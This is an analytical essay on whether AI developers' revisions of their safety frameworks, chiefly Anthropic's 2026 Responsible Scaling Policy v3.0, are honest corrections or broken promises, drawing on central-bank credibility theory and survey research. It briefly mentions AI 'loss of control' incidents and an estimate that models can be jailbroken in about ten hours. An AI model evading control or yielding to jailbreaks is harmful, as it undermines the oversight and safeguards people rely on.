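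The July attack had further consequences in November, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

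### When nobody can meet the requirement

Karnofsky argues that an unreachable safeguard also distorts the judgement about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, while its competitors carried on. He expected the public to gain little from this. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

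A simple calculation shows how the pressure works. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, H the harm from leaving a dangerous model without the extra safeguards, and C the cost of declaring the threshold crossed. A company that weighs one against the other will make the declaration when:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose H is 100. If the declaration means adding ASL-3 safeguards at a cost of 5, the company makes it whenever the probability that the model is over the threshold is above 5%. If it means a long pause at a cost of 60, the company waits until that probability passes 60%. With the same test results, a model with a 30% chance of being over the threshold would count as dangerous in the first case and safe in the second. This can happen without anyone lying, because people can delay the declaration by asking for a little more evidence when the results are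 ambiguous.

This is one person's account, and Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for a year, but later events fit it. When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, the declaration no longer committed it to ASL-4 security. That may have made the declaration easier, although the company also had other reasons to make it. OpenAI's declaration about Astra looks like a counterexample, because OpenAI's framework could have required a halt. But OpenAI could decide for itself what the Critical safeguards were, so it faced a delay of weeks.

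#### The jailbreak goal

Karnofsky contrasts the ASL-4 goals with the ASL-3 goal of making Claude resist jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons. He thinks a requirement works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and he counts the ASL-3 goal as a partial success.

Building the necessary classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the live product and keep them fast and cheap to run, while other staff handled complaints about blocked requests and decided which customers deserved exemptions. Partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. The teams doing this work had different managers and priorities, and a public goal gave them a common reason to cooperate. Karnofsky doubts they would have reached the same result without that goal, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

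Habryka disputes the success. He estimates that someone can still jailbreak practically any model with about ten hours of work, a trivial delay for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. He admits he has spent only about five hours on the question, so his figure is weak evidence. But he identifies a real danger in choosing goals by what a company can achieve, since Anthropic could meet the goal and still barely hinder a serious attacker.

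#### The case for an unreachable requirement

A defender of the old policy can reply that pause commitments are meant for cases where nobody can meet the requirement. If a model would be catastrophic in the hands of a hostile state, and no company can prevent such a state from getting it, the company should not build it yet. This is why the original policies based their required safeguards on the danger. Lowering the requirement to what a company can manage doesn't make the model safer. On this view, the way to fix biased assessment is to have someone without a stake in the answer decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

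Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone, on evidence that didn't convince others, would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't believe he can specify them well enough in advance to commit to it. He also doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long because of such a policy, and would rather companies admit this.

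The first answer is a reason to doubt that pausing alone would reduce the risk. It doesn't make the unprotected model safe, and Karnofsky doesn't claim that it does. An outside assessor would remove much of the pressure he describes, but wouldn't make a company obey a verdict that might delay it by several years. There is little evidence on whether a company would obey one. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and Anthropic has postponed its next flagship model by about two months. Neither company has yet faced and complied with a requirement that would stop it for years.

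## How revising a commitment affects trust

A developer may revise a threshold because it has learned something or because it never meant to keep the promise, and outsiders often can't tell which. Central banks and governments also make promises years ahead and sometimes abandon them, so economists and political scientists have studied the problem for decades.

### What credibility means

Credibility is the degree to which others expect a developer to keep a commitment when doing so requires a sacrifice. That condition matters because a company that keeps a promise to run a test it would have run anyway gives others little evidence of what it will do under pressure.

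*An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) measures credibility by the chance that a policymaker goes back on its plan in any given period. If that chance is 10% a year, a promise has a 90% chance of lasting one year and a 73% chance of lasting three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A threshold for models three years away is therefore less credible than the same threshold for next year's models. The paper assumes the chance stays constant. For an AI developer, the chance probably rises as the developer's models approach the threshold, because keeping the promise requires very little sacrifice until then.

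A developer whose leaders sincerely plan to pause can still lack credibility if others expect them to give in once a rival launches. A company that cares only about money can make a credible promise if breaking it would cost more than keeping it.

A company's competence is also separate from its willingness to keep a commitment. It might be determined to stop at a threshold but have tests too poor to show when it gets there. Better tests would solve that problem, but they wouldn't stop a company from ignoring the results.

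Transparency helps people notice when a developer breaks a promise, but it doesn't make the developer keep it. Karnofsky was transparent in admitting his doubts about promises to pause. Readers who share those doubts should trust all such promises less, including Anthropic's.

### Why a sensible promise becomes tempting to break

A policymaker can have good reason to make a promise and, later, good reason to break it, without having learned anything in between. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So unless the law forbids building there, they build, and the government then pays for the levees.

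Patents show how a promise can become unattractive to keep after it has worked. Inventors put money into new products because they expect a period of protection from copying. Once a product exists, the public would be better off if anyone could make it. But if a government cancelled each patent for this reason, inventors would stop expecting protection, and there would soon be few new inventions.

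Kydland and Prescott's main case was inflation. In their model:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

The natural rate is the level of unemployment when people have forecast inflation correctly, and λ is how much unemployment falls for each point of unexpected inflation. Suppose the natural rate is 5% and λ is 0.5. If people expect no inflation and the central bank produces 4%, unemployment falls to 3%. But people can see why the bank would do this, so they come to expect 4%. Unemployment then returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 4%. A bank that had to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment without the inflation.

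The background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, which Kydland and Prescott shared, calls this a problem of time consistency. The two economists wrote that policymakers need rules even though they are not "stupid or evil", because choosing what is best at each moment ignores how people's expectations shaped the situation.

A safety framework can fail like the flood plain announcement. Suppose a company says it won't release its next model without a certain safeguard, hoping this will make its engineers finish the safeguard in time. If the engineers expect management to relax the rule, they work on something else. The model is then ready before the safeguard, delay has become expensive, and management relaxes the rule.

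A safety framework can create the same temptation as the patent in Kydland and Prescott's example, where a government promises protection to encourage inventions but has reason to withdraw it once they exist. By the time a company has to hold back a model, its promise to do so may already have attracted researchers and persuaded rivals to adopt similar rules. Breaking the promise doesn't immediately undo those benefits. A company is also tempted by self-interest, which Kydland and Prescott left out because their policymakers wanted only what was best for society.

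They proposed simple rules, so that everyone could see a deviation, and wanted the rules to be slow to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that new economic rules should take effect only after two years. Under such a delay, the entry-level research threshold that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 would apply until February 2028. The delay would prevent a company from loosening a rule days before it took effect, but a mistaken rule would stay in force for several generations of models.

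### A price for breaking the rule

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann looked for a compromise between an unbreakable rule and no rule at all. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, which keeps inflation low in normal times. The government can dismiss the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so.

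In a mild downturn, the government wouldn't find it worthwhile to dismiss the central banker, so the banker can keep inflation low. In a severe one, the government would be willing to dismiss the banker, who knows this and allows just enough inflation to keep the job. As *Why Do Institutions Matter* (Lohmann 2003) explains, the government gets some flexibility without ever having to dismiss anyone.

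A company that can amend its own rules faces a simpler version of this choice. It breaks a rule when keeping it would be worse for the company than breaking it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Cost to the company of keeping the rule | If breaking it costs 0 | If breaking it costs 20 | If breaking it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound rule delays a launch briefly | 5 | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
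| A mistaken rule blocks a harmless model | 60 | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |
| A sound rule blocks a dangerous but lucrative model | 60 | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |

With a penalty of 20, the company makes the right choice about the brief delay and the harmless model, but it also releases the dangerous one. A government acting in the public interest would count the danger as a reason to keep the rule, but a company mainly counts its own losses, which can be just as large when the threshold is right as when it is wrong. So a fixed penalty will stop a company from breaking its word over trivial matters, but the penalty has to depend on the reason for the change to reliably separate honest corrections from changes made for profit.

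Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that even governments could make Lohmann's arrangement work. A government would have to choose exactly the right banker and set exactly the right penalty for overriding that person. The emergency is also hard to define in advance. The British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government might claim that an ordinary recession qualifies. A developer that allows itself to depart from its policy in "exceptional" conditions could likewise claim that ordinary conditions are exceptional.

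### What sets the price for an AI developer

In later work, Lohmann argues that the penalty for breaking a commitment comes from an audience, a group that notices when a policymaker breaks it and can do something about it. Audiences differ in how much they understand and how much they can harm the policymaker.

Voters can remove a government, but few will follow a technical excuse for breaking a commitment. Lohmann's example is the French government's commitment to fix the franc's value against the German mark. After German unification, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, set interest rates to suit conditions in Germany. France might have been justified in abandoning the fixed rate, but its government had reason to fear that voters would see only a humiliating devaluation.

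The Bundesbank had a more forgiving audience. From 1973 it announced a yearly target for the amount of money in the economy, and it regularly missed. Each time, it explained why to the banks, economists and wage negotiators who followed its work and could tell a good excuse from a bad one. Lohmann says the Bundesbank's reputation didn't suffer.

Safety frameworks resemble the Bundesbank's targets more than the franc. Few of Anthropic's customers probably knew what AI R&D-4 was, let alone that the company had removed it. Researchers, specialist journalists, some officials and the company's own employees do notice such changes and can judge the reasons for them, but most have little power over the company. Greenblatt publicly criticized the last-minute change to ASL-3 security in detail, yet there is no sign that this cost Anthropic any business.

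Employees probably have more influence than the other specialists, since developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Investors also have influence but may welcome a revision that lets a model launch sooner. Governments could impose the most serious consequence by treating a broken promise as a reason to pass binding law. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework would also make violations more serious for the company, though less so if it can amend the framework first.

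Other developers are also an audience. Lohmann describes how a government that breaks its word in one area can lose cooperation in others. If OpenAI persuaded its competitors to accept a shared limit on perplexity and then relaxed the limit for itself, those competitors would have little reason to join its next proposal. All of this is inference from a theory about governments and central banks, and nobody seems to have measured how much a revision harms an AI developer.

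If outsiders punish revisions as harshly as possible, developers may avoid making strong commitments. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies what policymakers would lose by breaking a strong commitment as a key reason they avoid making one. If critics punish every revision equally, developers can protect themselves by writing promises too vague to break.

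### How far one revision should lower trust

An observer should ask how much more often an insincere developer would have made the same revision than a sincere one. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of developers are sincere, 30% are insincere, and 30% of thresholds turn out to be mistaken. Suppose also that sincere developers revise a threshold only when it is mistaken, while insincere developers revise 90% of the time.

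The probability that a developer is sincere, given that it has revised a threshold, follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(sincere given a revision) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21 / 0.48 ≈ 0.44

One revision therefore lowers the probability that the developer is sincere from 70% to 44%. The observer is right to trust the developer less, even though every sincere developer that revised in the example had a good reason. If the developer had left its threshold alone, the probability would have risen to 94% (0.49 / 0.52).

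Suppose instead that honest mistakes are twice as common, so that sincere developers revise 60% of the time. A revision is then weaker evidence of opportunism, and the probability that the developer is sincere falls only to 61% (0.42 / 0.69). This may help AI developers, who can say that thresholds in a new field are bound to need correcting, but more frequent mistakes also make their promises less reliable from the start. An observer could expect a threshold to survive 52% of the time in the original example, but only 31% of the time here. A developer that says "everyone expects these rules to change" protects its reputation for honesty partly by giving up the claim that anyone should rely on the rules.

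#### What a reviewer can add

An independent reviewer can help by checking whether the old threshold was mistaken. Suppose the reviewer is right 90% of the time, and that 1,000 developers have one threshold each. Of these developers, 700 are sincere and 300 are opportunists. The sincere developers revise 210 thresholds, all of them mistaken. The opportunists revise all 90 of their mistaken thresholds and 180 sound ones, for a total of 270.

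| | Revisions of mistaken thresholds | Revisions of sound thresholds | Revisions the reviewer confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere developers | 210 | 0 | 189 |
| Opportunists | 90 | 180 | 81 + 18 = 99 |
| Total | 300 | 180 | 288 |

The reviewer confirms 90% of the revisions that fixed a mistake and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. The probability that a developer is sincere recovers from 44% to about 66% (189 out of 288) if the reviewer confirms the revision, and drops to about 11% (21 out of 192) if the reviewer rejects the developer's explanation.

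Even a perfect reviewer would only return the figure to its starting point of 70%. Opportunists correct real mistakes too, so confirming a mistake doesn't show whether the developer is an opportunist.

The reviewer's independence matters as much as its skill. Suppose it still confirms 90% of the justified revisions, but also confirms half of the unjustified ones because it hopes the developer will hire it again. It would then confirm 189 revisions by sincere developers and 171 by opportunists, so trust would recover only to 52.5%.

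#### Where the example is too simple

Not all revisions affect trust equally. Making a threshold stricter is little evidence of opportunism, because an opportunist seldom gains from a stricter rule. The timing of a revision also matters, as the dispute over ASL-3 security showed. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, but several of those revisions clarified or added to the policy, so it would be wrong to run the calculation eight times.

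Opportunists can also keep their promises when they lose little by doing so. In Mihov and Sibert's model, central bankers are either hawks, who always vote for zero inflation, or doves, who are tempted to raise output by surprising the public with inflation. A new dove may vote like a hawk to gain a reputation, then exploit it later. This is most attractive when economic shocks are small, because the dove then gives up little by voting for zero inflation.

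The same could be true of AI developers. Anthropic gave some evidence that it would follow its policy when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. But those safeguards were a fairly small burden, so activating them was much weaker evidence that Anthropic would have kept its former promise to stop.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013, the Bank of England announced that it did not intend to raise its main interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. It wanted people to know that it wouldn't raise rates at the first sign of economic recovery. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and City A.M.'s *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016* put the gap between that and the threshold at about 750,000 jobs. The US Federal Reserve already had a similar policy with a threshold of 6.5%, as Mainly Macro's *The MPC's Forward Guidance* (2013) pointed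 out.

The Bank also wrote escape clauses, which it called knockouts. According to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013), the guidance would lapse in any of three cases:

- the committee that sets interest rates thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months' time, against a target of 2%;
- people's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer "sufficiently well anchored";
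- the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates posed a significant threat to the financial system.

The Bank's governor, Mark Carney, argued that unemployment was a reliable and well-understood measure. He also thought the threshold would work whether or not productivity recovered. If workers became more productive, firms would need fewer new staff, unemployment would fall slowly, and rates could stay low for longer.

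The 7% threshold was concrete, and anyone could check it against the unemployment rate published by the national statistics office. But the Bank had misjudged how soon unemployment would fall that far. It hadn't expected the rate to drop below 7% until 2016, according to The Independent's *Mark Carney switches forward guidance rules*. Within six months, almost half a million more people had found work, productivity had barely improved, and unemployment was down to 7.1%.

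The Bank of England didn't think the economy was ready for higher interest rates. Its *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) estimated that the country could still produce 1% to 1.5% more without straining its capacity. About half of this slack came from unemployment, which the Bank thought could fall to between 6% and 6.5% in the medium term. Most of the rest came from people who had jobs but wanted longer hours, whom the unemployment rate doesn't count. The Bank knew in 2013 that this rate was an incomplete measure, but chose it partly because the public understood it.

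The replacement guidance had no unemployment figure. The Bank said it would try to use up the slack in the economy over two to three years and, when the time came, raise rates only gradually. The new guidance matched the Bank's real concern more closely but was harder to check. Johnstone (2014) reported in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* that analysts called the policy confusing.

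#### What happened to the Bank's credibility

The evidence is limited. The Bank of England's *Minutes January 2014* (2014) record that financial markets had brought forward the expected date of the first rate rise by a few months, to spring 2015. Economists surveyed by Reuters now expected unemployment to reach 7% sooner, but hadn't changed their forecast for the rate rise. They seem to have understood that the Bank would reconsider its rate at 7% but might still decide to wait.

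Short-term interest rates rose after the February report, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2014). Investors may have doubted the Bank's promise to keep rates low, or they may have seen a stronger economy. The Bank judged in February that medium-term expectations of inflation were still well anchored, so people apparently hadn't lost faith in its 2% target. But this was the Bank's assessment of its own success, made just as the new guidance came out. There seems to be no study that isolates how the revision affected the credibility of either central bank.

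Both banks kept the substance of their promises. The Federal Reserve dropped its unemployment threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7%, but didn't raise rates until December 2015. The Bank of England didn't raise rates until November 2017.

The main reason to be careful with the comparison to the Bank of England is that the Bank kept its promise not to raise interest rates before unemployment fell to 7%. That figure had become a poor guide to what would happen next, so the Bank explained what it would do after unemployment reached it. A developer that loosens a safety threshold as a model approaches it is doing something closer to raising rates at 7.5%, which would have broken the Bank's promise.

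The Bank also had a fixed inflation target, set by the government, that anyone could compare with published prices. People could lose confidence in the unemployment threshold and still trust the Bank to control inflation. When Anthropic revised its thresholds, outsiders had no similar target to check, because Anthropic had not put a number on its "acceptable levels" of risk.

### Leaders who back down

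Political scientists have tested directly whether the public punishes broken commitments, mostly by asking people about leaders who threaten military force. In theory, a threat is more believable if the leader would lose support at home by backing down. This loss of support is hard to measure in real crises because leaders who expect it will avoid making empty threats.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by putting experiments into opinion surveys. Participants read about an invented foreign crisis. In some versions the US president threatened to intervene and then didn't, while in others he stayed out from the beginning. He didn't intervene in either case, so any difference in approval came from the broken threat. Tomz found that people disapproved more of the president who backed down, across a wide range of conditions, and that the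 penalty grew as the president escalated the crisis.

The penalty for backing down may be too small to change what a leader does. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that Tomz didn't compare the support a leader loses by backing down with the support lost by going to war. A president who would lose more support by fighting than by backing down still has a reason to back down. Trager's study therefore used two large survey experiments to measure approval after every outcome, including war. The same comparison is needed for AI companies. A survey might show that a broken promise damages a company's reputation, but the company could still prefer that damage to delaying its best model for a year.

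In 2012, Levendusky and Horowitz tested whether a president could reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining the decision. Participants in their survey experiments were less critical when they read that the president had backed down because of new information, which suggests that ordinary people can forgive a justified reversal. Lohmann was more pessimistic about the public, though her examples involved economic arguments that are much harder to follow than a sentence in a survey.

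Researchers disagree about how solid this evidence is. *Is There a Trump Effect*, a later experiment on threats and partisanship, describes past studies as consistently finding that supporters of both parties disapprove of leaders who risk the country's credibility. Bearce and Cook (2015) call the results of such experiments "somewhat mixed".

People may also care more about the policy than about the broken promise. *Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2012) reports an experiment on international agreements designed to separate reactions to the two. The same distinction applies to safety frameworks. Someone who never wanted AI companies to slow down has little reason to punish one for withdrawing a promise to pause, while someone who thinks the companies should stop altogether may condemn them whether or not they keep their word.

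#### How much of this applies to AI companies

The experiments probably overstate how strongly the public would react to a revised safety framework. Participants learn in a few lines what the president promised and what he did. A person would have had to compare two versions of a technical definition to notice that Anthropic had raised its AI research threshold in July 2026. Voters can also remove a president, whereas most people have no say in who runs an AI company.

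The survey may also make an explanation look more useful than it would be in practice, because participants have little reason to doubt that the new information exists. A developer usually holds most of the evidence about its own models, and it benefits if people accept its account. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, links the penalty to whether citizens can find out if a policy was a good one. They may learn this from politicians, who have their own motives, or from news coverage, which may be inaccurate or biased. Outsiders judging a developer have a similar problem unless someone independent can see the test results.

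No published survey appears to measure how a revision changes trust in an AI company's commitments. Asking people whether they trust AI companies wouldn't isolate this effect, because their answers also reflect their experience of the products, the news that week and their fears about their jobs.

A better test would follow Tomz's design. Researchers could show all participants the same promise from an invented developer, then tell some that the developer kept it and others that it loosened the threshold. Some of the second group would also read that the developer had new evidence, or that an independent reviewer agreed with the change. Participants would then rate how likely the developer was to keep its other promises, because a revision could do lasting damage to trust in those. The sample would need to include policy specialists and AI researchers as well as the general public, because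 these specialists and researchers are the most likely to notice a real revision.

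## Correction or broken promise: the dispute over Anthropic's 2026 policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it no longer promised to hold a model back if the safeguards weren't ready. *Time* magazine reported that the company was dropping the policy's central pledge. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The two sides disagree about what the company had promised before and how firmly, though they mostly agree about what the new text says.

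### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic had promised to keep risk acceptable, which Williams and Freund took to imply a pause whenever the safeguards fell short. Anthropic deleted that language. It also stopped setting safeguards two levels ahead of its current models, so the references to ASL-4 are gone. Protection against theft by states is now one of several industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" but doesn't promise to follow alone. Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer appear in the policy, and neither do cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. Anthropic didn't explain these omissions.

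Anthropic kept every existing protection. It still promises at least ASL-3 safeguards for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A Responsible Scaling Officer still oversees the policy, staff can still report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

Most of the additions are forms of disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it decided to go ahead with them. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if Anthropic judges them significantly riskier than its public ones. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments" and will grade its own progress.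 It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence they work better and cost about the same.

Outside review of a Risk Report is required only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable". A model is highly capable if it can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic therefore gave up a limit on its own conduct and offered more information instead, most of it self-reported.

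### The defence and the objections to it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it most fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a large financial interest in the company's success, but he states his premises clearly enough for readers to test each one.

#### The policy could always change

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and he thought of the 2023 text as a first version. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. He also denies that the company can change its commitments whenever it likes, noting that he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

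One person who replied to him, writing as aysja, had expected that Anthropic might adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but thought few people would have predicted that it would remove the if-then commitments. Oliver Habryka compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them. The policy had always allowed amendments, but a user who had relied on the promise would still feel deceived.

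A company that reserves the right to amend a policy gives fair warning that details will change, but much weaker warning that it will withdraw its main promise. Mowshowitz notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy described a higher bar for changing commitments than the company eventually applied. Karnofsky concedes part of this, saying that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

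#### Pausing alone would not reduce the risk

Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't think AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gladly slow down if the others did. He also argues that a company with a good chance of winning a race is more persuasive when it proposes that everyone stop. Anthropic makes the related point in the policy itself that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind.

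Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but they think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have moved governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would have the same effect. They add that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky himself accepts that "We can't leave this up to the companies". Another reader, I.M.J. McInnis, objected that Anthropic treats political will as something outside its control, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has dismissed a pause in his essays.

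Even if this premise is true, Anthropic knew most of it in 2023. It already had competitors then, and according to aysja, it explicitly refused in its first policy to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. The political climate did change. Karnofsky recalls that hopes for strict regulation were near their peak when the first policies came out, and Anthropic says governments have since put more weight on competitiveness and growth. But Karnofsky also says this change was no longer new by February 2026. The premise better supports the view that Anthropic should never have made the promise than the view that it had learned something new.

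#### The old terms distorted the company's work

An earlier section covers Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models were below the higher thresholds. Aysja drew the opposite lesson from it. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a costly pause distorted Anthropic's judgement, that is a reason to doubt the company can govern itself, and removing the commitment to pause leaves it free to release a dangerous model. Karnofsky replied that the pressure was an ordinary psychological one, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and didn't show a failure of governance.

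The 2026 policy can be both a correction and a broken promise. Anthropic can report a high risk more honestly now that doing so doesn't oblige it to stop, but the report also does less to prevent harm, since the company still has the same commercial reasons to launch.

#### An early, open revision is better than a late one

Karnofsky thought that a change at the last possible moment would encourage other companies to lower their standards, and that this moment might come soon. Anthropic says it could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

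Several critics accept this premise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting that it wasn't going to keep its promises, which he considers more honest than breaking them quietly later. Williams and Freund prefer the rewrite to keeping the promise and stopping, which would have left Anthropic behind its rivals. They also prefer it to keeping the promise and later using its escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

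But the change was early only relative to the highest thresholds. Anthropic's models were already approaching the lower AI research threshold, which version 3.0 removed. People outside the company also had little notice. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says that staff could read early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 from January 2025. Anthropic was therefore considering whether to withdraw the commitment for more than a year while its published policy still contained it.

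### What employees had told people

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. His best written evidence is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. After someone complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage that committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and called the complaint lazy. He also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

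After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger replied that Habryka had misread him. He said he had argued that the text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, not that the text would never change. He added that the policies were always supposed to work by becoming regulation, and that people should now expect less of them because this had become very unlikely. Habryka answered that the original complaint was about when Anthropic would *actually* pause. He said that depended on whether its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea, since they could rewrite the policy if they didn't.

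Hubinger's reading fits his literal words, but a reader at the time would have had little reason to think he was describing a rule the company might delete. Thomas thinks the exchange is a poor example, but he concedes that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments look more "ironclad" than they were. He calls this poor judgement that deserves criticism and includes himself among those at fault.

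#### Who relied on the promise

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, accused Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He said it had also used them to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more open to strict regulation. He suspected that the commitments had helped attract investors too, but couldn't confirm it.

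Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but he thought an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says Anthropic employees gave him that assurance in 2022 to justify working at a company in the AI race. He says the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that justification once the company had moved to the frontier.

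Karnofsky expects some truth in such claims but is surprised by how few specifics he has seen about who promised what and who acted on it. His complaint is reasonable, since the evidence is mainly a few people's recollections and nobody has counted how many people took a job, invested or softened their criticism because of the policy. Thomas's admission is the most persuasive evidence because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

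#### Being right to change course

Habryka thinks Anthropic's old policy was unworkable, that the company should never have published it, and that abandoning it was the right decision. But he thinks people who break promises should answer for it, even when breaking them is right. Mowshowitz agrees and argues that Anthropic should now say it "intends" to do things, because it has shown that its commitments are open to change.

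Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a looser commitment is a worse one. Readers who can see the evidence behind a change could do this, but most outsiders can't see it. A company's decision to loosen its own rule is therefore one of the few things they can judge by.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the policy at first but became more positive as they studied the details. Losing the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still fault the company for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding. They also fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything like the new reports.

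### Three escape clauses

Both sides appeal to the old escape clause, a written condition under which Anthropic could depart from its commitment. METR had suggested such clauses in 2023, so that cautious developers wouldn't stop while reckless ones carried on. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a very narrow one, for an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2, Anthropic broadened the clause and put it in a footnote to section 7.1.7. OpenAI wrote its own escape clause in April 2025.

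| | What must happen first | What the developer may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | The developer believes that the risk from others' continued scaling is unacceptably high and has exhausted other ways to prevent it | Continue scaling, in some scenarios | Tell its staff, board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |
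| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards in that area, if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk | Announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share evidence of this |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Nothing | Go ahead without the safeguards it recommends to the industry | Explain the decision in a Risk Report |

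Suppose Anthropic is narrowly ahead of its rivals when one of its models crosses a high threshold, and it can't provide the safeguards. The clause in version 2 wouldn't help, because no other developer has passed the threshold or is about to. OpenAI's clause wouldn't apply either. METR's might, but only if Anthropic was prepared to tell the authorities that its own work was unsafe. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can proceed and give its reasons. Mowshowitz sees this as the main difference, since the company is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first.

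If Anthropic justifies the decision partly by arguing that it adds little to existing risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Karnofsky says the report must also compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The old clause imposed similar duties, but only if a rival had acted recklessly first.

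Version 3.0 is firmer on one point, because Anthropic now promises ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other developers do. The old clause covered every safeguard, so a reckless competitor could in principle have released Anthropic from ASL-3. OpenAI's clause sets no fixed minimum and requires only that OpenAI stay safer than the developer that prompted the change.

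### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

In April 2025, when OpenAI changed its escape clause, it also removed persuasion as a category in its framework. The 2023 version had tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe and do, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. Under that version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored High in any category after safeguards. The company had rated several models Medium for persuasion, one grade below the limit, including GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

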